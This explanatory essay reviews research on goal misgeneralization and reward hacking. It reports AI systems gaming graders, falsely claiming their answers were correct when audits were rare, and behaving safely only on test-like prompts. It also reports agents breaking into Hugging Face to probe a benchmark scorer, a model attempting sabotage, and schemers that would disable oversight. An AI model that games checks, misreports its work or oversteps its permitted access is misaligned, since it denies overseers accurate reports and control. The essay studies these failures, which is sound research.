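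A goal that differs from the specified one is also not necessarily worse for people. Carlsmith credits Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, with the observation that a system can turn out well even when its designers specified the wrong goal, if it misgeneralizes to one they would like. The importance of the difference also depends on how the system pursues its goal. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that alien motives would be a problem in systems that pursue long-term goals extremely hard, but argues that developers don't need to build such systems.

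The toy results support a more modest argument than the one about a vast space of arbitrary goals. Several goals fit the training data, the agent learns one that is easy for it to learn, and that goal may stop correlating with reward in new conditions. This is enough to make goal misgeneralization a serious problem, even if the learned goal isn't strange.

### Could these experiments have found a strange goal?

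The absence of strange goals from the results is limited evidence against a vast space of arbitrary goals, because most of the experiments were unlikely to reveal them. The worlds were small and contained few things that an agent could learn to pursue. A maze, for example, has walls, a mouse and a piece of cheese. Brown and Young's model covered only colours and shapes, so if one of their agents had also had a goal involving the pattern of the walls, its effects would have appeared as noise.

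In most cases, the researchers also chose the proxy in advance. During training, they put the cheese in the corner or made chests more common than keys, and then they changed that one feature in the test. Such a test distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal and little else. That was enough for Langosco and colleagues, who needed only one plausible proxy for their argument.

If the test also contained no green skies, the imaginary agent that moves right except under a green sky would look exactly like an ordinary right-running agent. If an ordinary agent has a 95 per cent chance of passing the test for "moves right", and one with strange exceptions of this kind has a 90 per cent chance, then passing favours the ordinary goal by a ratio of only 95 to 90, which should hardly change anyone's opinion.

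Researchers described the agents' behaviour in human terms, which can hide how strange it is. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found signs that many agents relied on a single colour channel, which the description "goes for yellow things" makes sound like an ordinary preference. They also found a few agents with preferences that nobody had predicted. These goals looked odder on closer inspection, but they still concerned visible features of the objects.

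Belrose and Pope have a principled reason not to worry about hidden differences of this kind. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. Where the frog evolved, small black dots were usually flies, so evolution had no way to select frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Fodor thought there must be a fact about which of the two the frog is after, but Belrose and Pope deny this. In their view, describing goals is just a way of sorting patterns of behaviour, and a selection process only needs to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet.

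This helps against the worry that a goal might be wrong in some way that never affects behaviour, but not with CoinRun, where the two descriptions of the agent's goal predicted different behaviour as soon as the coin moved. The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "the situations that a system is likely to meet", and goal misgeneralization concerns situations that designers didn't foresee. Belrose and Pope suggest predicting an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data. In CoinRun, that behaviour is both moving right and getting the coin, and they acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns become more influential in new situations.

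They add that counting goals makes sense only if a system has a separate "goal slot", whose contents someone could change without changing its skills. The maze network provides mixed evidence on whether it has such a slot. Changing a single number sent the agent to a different place without impairing its ability to navigate, much as changing a goal slot would. But the edit seems to have changed the network's information about where the cheese was, and Mini and colleagues did not isolate a part that makes the agent go for cheese.

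The choice of cases is a second source of bias. Researchers wanted to demonstrate misgeneralization, and some adjusted their games until they saw it clearly, so the experiments don't show how often it happens in ordinary training. The Cultural Transmission agent is the best check on both biases because its developers weren't trying to produce a wrong goal. It too learned a close correlate of reward, but it is only one case, and its developers deliberately kept it dependent on its partner.

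A fairer test would train many agents in a richer world without a planted proxy, then let a search procedure change anything about the levels, including features no one suspected. The regret-based methods described earlier already search for levels where an agent does badly. After training, researchers could use such a search to find situations where an agent stays skilful but loses reward, and then investigate what it was pursuing there. If agents usually turned out to be pursuing simple correlates of reward, that would be much stronger evidence against a vast space of arbitrary goals than the present results.

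### What evolution adds

Evolution is the main example of goal misgeneralization outside computers, and no experimenter designed the proxy. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, but humans care about food, love and much else. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an early essay on the subject, Yudkowsky imagines creatures that care only about spreading their genes. They would eat because they had worked out that they needed food to reproduce, and they would give up candy as soon as it interfered with reproduction.

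Yudkowsky and Soares explain why evolution didn't produce creatures that pursue reproduction as a deliberate goal. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring would need to understand winter, eating and mating. An instinct to hoard nuts was far easier to produce. It was also easier for genes to connect pleasure with sweetness than with nutrition, which our ancestors didn't understand.

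Yudkowsky and Soares also report an informal online poll, with more than 1,500 responses, that asked whether people would pay 1 dollar for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes. This is the genetic equivalent of having more than 20,000 children. Only 51.1 per cent said yes, and about 30 per cent did at a price of 10,000 dollars. Although Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the question described the offer as coming from "a shady superbeing", a creature that cared only about its genes would have readily accepted the offer.

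*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) paraphrases the argument that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other contexts from knowing how selection or training shaped it. On this argument, an observer of our ancestors' evolution could hardly have foreseen a taste for ice cream, the sweetener sucralose or sex with contraception.

The same examples can support the opposite conclusion, because food, sex and friendship are not a random sample from the space of possible goals. All of them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that sweetness correlated with nutrition, and nutrition with reproduction. The invention of sucralose was hard to foresee, but anyone who knew that humans like sweet things could have guessed that they would like sucralose once it existed. Human drives resemble "move right" in that they are close correlates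 of what evolution selected for, but can lead to very different outcomes when conditions change.

Evolution also differs from training in a way that limits the comparison. Hubinger and colleagues note that early humans couldn't learn from their senses that DNA exists, so a desire to spread it would have required a built-in model of DNA. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, could see the coin. Evolution's failure to give us a goal we had no concept of is therefore weak evidence about learners that can represent the intended goal.

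But Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect proxies even from learners that can represent the intended goal. A child that cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child that dislikes pain can skip that reasoning. In more complex environments, a good proxy saves more reasoning, and there are more proxies to learn. Going to a visible coin takes no such reasoning, so harder tasks may favour proxies more strongly than experiments like CoinRun suggest.

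Evolution and PPO also differ in what they act on. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that animals do most of their learning within their lifetimes and lose it when they die, while evolution only slightly shifts the balance of traits in the next generation. Pope is discussing the growth of human abilities, but the difference also matters for goals. Evolution could influence what people want only indirectly, through genes that build a learning brain, whereas PPO adjusts the network that chooses the actions.

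*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical response to the book, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim about alien preferences with this analogy rather than evidence. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* keeps a biological comparison but replaces natural selection with a breeder. A breeder who notices an unwanted trait can select against it, much as Langosco and colleagues could move the coin once they suspected that their agent was ignoring it. This makes the outlook better than unguided evolution suggests, but a breeder can select only on what the animals do in the conditions they live in, so a dog bred in a house without sheep may turn out to chase them.

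## How far the results extend to capable systems

The agents described so far began with random weights, and most of them saw a small image or grid and trained on one game. By contrast, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune them, training them further on a smaller set of examples, and use reinforcement learning to reward good answers, working code or completed tasks. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the network can already represent many human concepts.

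The number of training stages also matters, since Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. But the number of concepts the learner has is probably a more important difference. Having more concepts could make the intended goal easier to learn, but could also give the learner many more proxies.

### Why human concepts might help

A CoinRun agent had to learn to recognize coins from scratch. A pretrained language model already has concepts such as "correct answer" and "honest", so further training only has to connect its behaviour to them. In terms of Marty and colleagues' formula, pretraining should reduce the fixed description length of many goals that would be too complex for a new network to learn early.

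Anthropic's *Persona selection model* offers a related theory. To predict text well, a network has to generate realistic conversations and stories about people. Anthropic suggests that this might help explain why modern training tends to create human-like AIs. If later training mostly selects among characters the network can already portray, it should usually produce goals that people would recognize.

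Designers can also tell a language model what they want. The yellow-line agents had no information about whether colour or shape mattered, but a written instruction can name the shape.

### Why they might add proxies

A learner with more concepts can represent more things that correlate with reward. A model rewarded for good answers might learn to aim for the truth, for the user's agreement, or for whatever an examiner would accept. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how language-model agents fail, warns that feedback may reward appearing correct instead of completing the task. In a long task, even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many actions before anyone detects it.

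Scoring well with the grading process is another possible proxy goal. CoinRun agents had no information about their reward, but language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of models reasoning about whether they are in training and what a likely grading system would score best.

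In 2022, Shah and colleagues described a hypothetical case of goal misgeneralization in which a company trains a system to write changes to software, and human programmers click a "merge" button to accept the good ones. The system learns to pursue clicks on the button. For a long time, writing useful code is the best way to get them. Once the system understands its situation well enough, it steals money and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible in its details, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

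The goal "get a high score" is harder to eliminate than a proxy such as "move right", because a system that pursues reward doesn't lose any as long as it correctly judges what the graders will accept. If designers add a situation where the grader and the intended goal disagree, training rewards the system for satisfying the grader. If they correct the grader, a reward-seeking system behaves as intended in training but keeps its goal. Designers could try to catch it in situations where it wrongly believes that nobody is grading, but this might only teach it to recognize more accurately when it is being graded.

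More detailed grading doesn't obviously help. Process reward models score each step of a model's reasoning and can expose errors before the final answer. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that most of the evidence for them comes from mathematics and doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. The same is true of some intended goals, such as giving the correct answer to a sum. The argument is stronger when the intended goal is complicated, because "whatever scores well" may then be the shorter description.

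A system could learn to seek approval through goal misgeneralization if the graders were right throughout training, or through reward hacking if they sometimes rewarded bad work that looked good. Both could easily happen during a long training run.

### An early case: needless questions

In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing 10 example conversations. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3, and the computer asked for both values before answering. The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns.

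Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknown variables, but it asked needless questions when there were none. For 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but every example contained at least one question. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

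This counts as goal misgeneralization under the researchers' definition, because the examples were all correct and Gopher could add 6 and 2. But the researchers gave no reward and didn't change the model's weights, so we can learn from it how a model extended a pattern in its prompt, but nothing about what reinforcement learning produces.

Shah and colleagues' other language-model case is harder to classify. OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training contained mostly innocent questions, the goal of giving informative answers would have earned as much reward as the intended goal. However, OpenAI had told the people comparing answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, the cause would be incorrect feedback rather than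 goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the feedback on such questions was inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the matter open.

### A CoinRun for language models

A recent experiment reproduces the CoinRun design much more closely. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on 1,266 school mathematics problems, rewritten as multiple-choice questions with four options. The correct answer was always option A. The models earned reward for choosing the correct option and for using the right format. Wrong answers never earned the reward for correctness, but always choosing A earned as much as solving the problems. This is goal misgeneralization, and Mishra and colleagues classify it that way, although the paper's title refers to reward hacking.

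The models were tested on 135 new questions with the correct option in random positions. After training on shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, got about 67 per cent right and chose A about 33 per cent of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it got about 26 per cent right and chose A 99 per cent of the time.

The models hadn't simply forgotten their mathematics. Mishra and colleagues checked how often a model's written reasoning reached the right number but its final choice was a wrong option, usually A:

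| Model | After training on shuffled options | After training with the answer always at A | After further training on shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% |

A CoinRun agent that ran past a visible coin might never have learned to recognize coins. These models worked out the answer and then didn't choose it, so a lack of skill didn't cause their failure.

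The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted the proxy and kept their high accuracy. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), may explain this. It samples several answers to the same question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If a model already solves nearly every problem, its answers all earn the same reward, so training hardly pushes it towards A. Pretraining would then be protecting the intended goal. But this explanation is incomplete, because Llama 3.1-8B was also good at these problems, and its accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models are susceptible.

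The first of the three training stages may have favoured the proxy, "choose A", because the models had to give a letter without writing out any reasoning. This restriction makes a mathematics problem much harder to solve but does not make it harder to choose A.

The habit also spread to questions unlike those in training. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent after shuffled training. In another test, it had to choose between a harmful act and honest work. It picked the harmful act in 84 per cent of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The test used only one prompt, but the reversal shows that the model was choosing by position and had no preference for the harmful act.

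After another 200 training steps on shuffled options, Llama 3.2-3B's reasoning and choices mostly agreed again on mathematics, but two of its runs still chose A on more than 70 per cent of the general-knowledge questions. Training on examples from one subject that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal therefore didn't reliably remove the proxy in other subjects.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four more training games for language models, only one of which resembles CoinRun. In that game, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles. The models learned to rely on the style, so they behaved safely on prompts that looked like a test and unsafely on others. The other three games involve reward hacking. In one, models graded their own answers and learned to claim they were correct when audits were rare. IBM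 Research also found that cheating learned in one game could transfer to another, and that a model fine-tuned on the output of a cheating model cheated more.

### Which motivations does training reinforce?

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a general account of how reinforcement learning shapes an AI's motivations. *Physics of RL*, an online post that builds on the model, summarizes it as the idea that training strengthens cognitive patterns that correlate with high reward. A cognitive pattern here is any part of the system's processing that influences its actions, such as a tendency to look for the tests that a program must pass.

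One of the model's authors explains the mechanism further in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. A pattern leads to actions, the actions affect reward, reward changes the weights, and the weights determine which patterns have influence once developers deploy the system. To predict what will drive the deployed system, we should therefore ask which patterns take actions in training that cause their own selection. The post names three main answers:

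| Motivation | What it aims for | Why training reinforces it | What it would probably do after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kludge | A collection of things that led to reward in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that fits the known test cases | Each of them brings in reward | Repeat those habits, with little ability to carry out completely new strategies |
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or its own continued influence, for its own sake | It does whatever scores well | Look for new ways to score well |
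| Schemer | A long-term goal that requires power | It scores well so that it will have influence later | Try to gain power, for example by disabling oversight |

The toy agents fit the first row. "Move right" is a kludge with a single part, and the agents knew nothing about their training, so they could hardly have been fitness-seekers or schemers. Capable language models can have that knowledge. A schemer's long-term goal could be almost anything, which is the basis of the counting argument discussed earlier.

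All three motivations produce whatever behaviour training selects for most strongly, so a model with any of them will exploit a loophole in the reward. Reward hacking alone therefore doesn't show whether a model seeks reward in general or has just learned some tricks. The author considers this distinction important because a coherent reward-seeker would have an incentive to find creative ways to get reward as it became more capable, while a kludge of habits suited to training probably wouldn't generalize to such strategies.

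As with the goals in CoinRun, inductive bias and earlier training must determine which of several equally high-scoring motivations a system learns. The author acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system's motivations change when it reflects on them, which might be the main influence. The model also leaves out changes after deployment, when many copies of a system may exchange information and develop something like a culture.

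### When training selects between ready-made policies

Barzdukas and colleagues turned a special case of this idea into mathematics and an experiment. They treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_{i}w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $w_i$ is the share of the time that the model follows policy $i$. Training leaves the policies alone and changes only the scores $\eta_i$ that determine their shares. If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ and the whole mixture earns $\bar r$, each score changes at the rate

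$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the share of any policy that earns less than the highest reward shrinks to zero. They also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with the larger share increases its lead. This happens because the model follows that policy more often, so reward reinforces it more often.

Suppose three policies start with shares of 30, 20 and 50 per cent. The first two always earn a reward of 1, and the third always earns 0. By the time the third policy's share has fallen to 5 per cent, the first has about 70 per cent and the second about 25 per cent, even though they earned the same reward. If the first is a proxy and the second is the intended goal, training has made a small initial preference for the proxy from pretraining much larger.

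The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on 1,500 written answers to multiple-choice questions. Half of the answers came from a policy called Alice, which correctly answered questions labeled "A" and refused those labeled "B". The other half came from Bob, which did the opposite. The questions were otherwise identical. After this stage, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

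The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled "A", rewarding only correct answers. The model began answering as Alice almost every time. Averaged over five random seeds, its accuracy on "A" questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while its accuracy on "B" questions fell from 40 per cent to zero. Training on "B" questions had the reverse effect. Three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

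The reward was correct, so this isn't reward hacking. It also isn't an ordinary loss of ability, because the same model could answer the same questions under a different label. But Barzdukas and colleagues themselves put the two policies into the model, so the result shows only that such a failure is possible, not how common it is.

The same limit applies to a second version, in which the labels were years and each policy refused questions from after its own cutoff. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 taught the model to answer each in turn, but its accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. None of the policies in the mixture answered questions from 2027, so training had no such policy to select. Barzdukas and colleagues intend this as a warning about the proposal to keep a system safe by regularly training it on recent tasks. If a system misbehaves only on tasks from after its latest training,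 that behavior could persist through every update.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied the other failure by converting the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, into text. In several of these games, the training reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers want.

In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow without ever completing a lap. GPT-5-mini, which had no training on the game, settled into this loop. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model than the ones Mishra and colleagues used, completed laps.

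Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models did badly by both measures. Afterwards, the two largest earned a reward of about 22 in Boat Race by going back and forth, but their hidden score was near zero out of a maximum of about 50. The model that completed laps had earned a reward of about 24, so the reward for racing was only slightly higher than the reward for going back and forth.

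This is reward hacking because the training game rewarded the wrong behaviour, with no change of situation, but its cause is still relevant to goal misgeneralization. Prior knowledge made the proxy easier to find because the models could read the grid and spot a nearby source of reward straight away. They therefore never tried a full lap, and training reinforced the only strategy they had tried. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the result, and neither a longer record of past moves nor a more precise way of assigning credit to individual steps prevented it.

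Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which had not trained on the game, to complete laps raised its average hidden score from about −9 to 22. This was still below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told, though some of the remaining gap may reflect a difference in skill.

In another game, Island Navigation, the smaller models failed in a way that fits neither category. The reward was correct, but the models misidentified water as the goal and walked into it, which ended the episode and avoided the penalty for each further step. They scored badly in training, so they had not learned the task.

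Good behaviour can be just as misleading about motives. In a game that tests whether an agent will accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch tile for an item to collect.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a language model in ways that have no counterpart in the toy agents. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code; for instance, it recommended a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband.

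On a selected set of such questions, 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for the more capable GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

In two of their control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the assistant seems to have during fine-tuning.

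"Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs" treats emergent misalignment as distinct from goal misgeneralization because it appears as scattered harmful behaviour rather than the pursuit of a goal. It isn't reward hacking either, since the fine-tuning used examples and no reward. But it does affect how we should extend the toy results, because the toy agents nearly always pursued something that training had connected with reward, while nothing in the coding examples connected security flaws with violence. That connection probably came from pretraining text, in which people who secretly do one kind of harm often do others. For a language model, then, the features that accompany the trained behaviour may include any that human writing associates with it.

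Research on the mechanism supports this. Betley and colleagues describe other researchers' finding that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature inside a model, which then became active on unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. As in Brown and Young's mazes, the outcome depended on what the network had learned earlier. But the misalignment doesn't come from post-training the model to be a safe assistant, because Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had only been pretrained.

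Reward hacking can apparently cause the same kind of change. In 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training programme. The model learned to cheat, which is ordinary reward hacking, but it also began to do things that had not been rewarded, including attempting sabotage. Betley and colleagues cite a separate study in which models that learned to exploit the scoring of harmless tasks became more broadly misaligned.

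These changes may not go very deep. Betley and colleagues found that their models gave more misaligned answers when the format of a question resembled the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but that this was largely due to differences in answer length. With lengths matched, researchers could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again. The paper suggests that some of the misalignment may reflect surface features of the data rather than a stable change in the model.

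### One incident, two explanations

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An early report in The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described their aim as stealing the benchmark's solutions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later examined the agents' reasoning and messages and judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the automated scorer worked.

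We would expect this if training had given the agents a general goal of scoring well. But we might also expect it from agents that had no such goal and took passing the benchmark to be their task. Many of them had an assignment that a mistake had made impossible, so they could pass only by tricking the scorer. Under either explanation, we would expect the agents to want to know how the scorer worked.

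The agents recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their task, so they probably didn't innocently misunderstand the rules. This doesn't explain why passing outweighed the rules. About 700 agents took part, but they exchanged messages and divided up the work, so they don't count as 700 independent observations of what such an agent pursues.

METR investigated the incident but not the earlier training. Without knowing what that training rewarded, we can't say whether a learned goal of scoring well would be goal misgeneralization or the result of rewarding earlier cheating. METR has called for investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them. Existing methods may not be adequate for this. *From personas to intentions*, a proposal for a science of AI motivations, argues that most of them describe behaviour without distinguishing between rival explanations.

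To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could give isolated copies of the same agents the same impossible assignments and change only the instructions. The new instructions would state clearly that an honest report of failure counts as success and that no score depends on capturing the target. Agents that had only been following their interpretation of the task should then report that it is impossible. If the agents kept looking for the scorer, the goal more likely came from their training.
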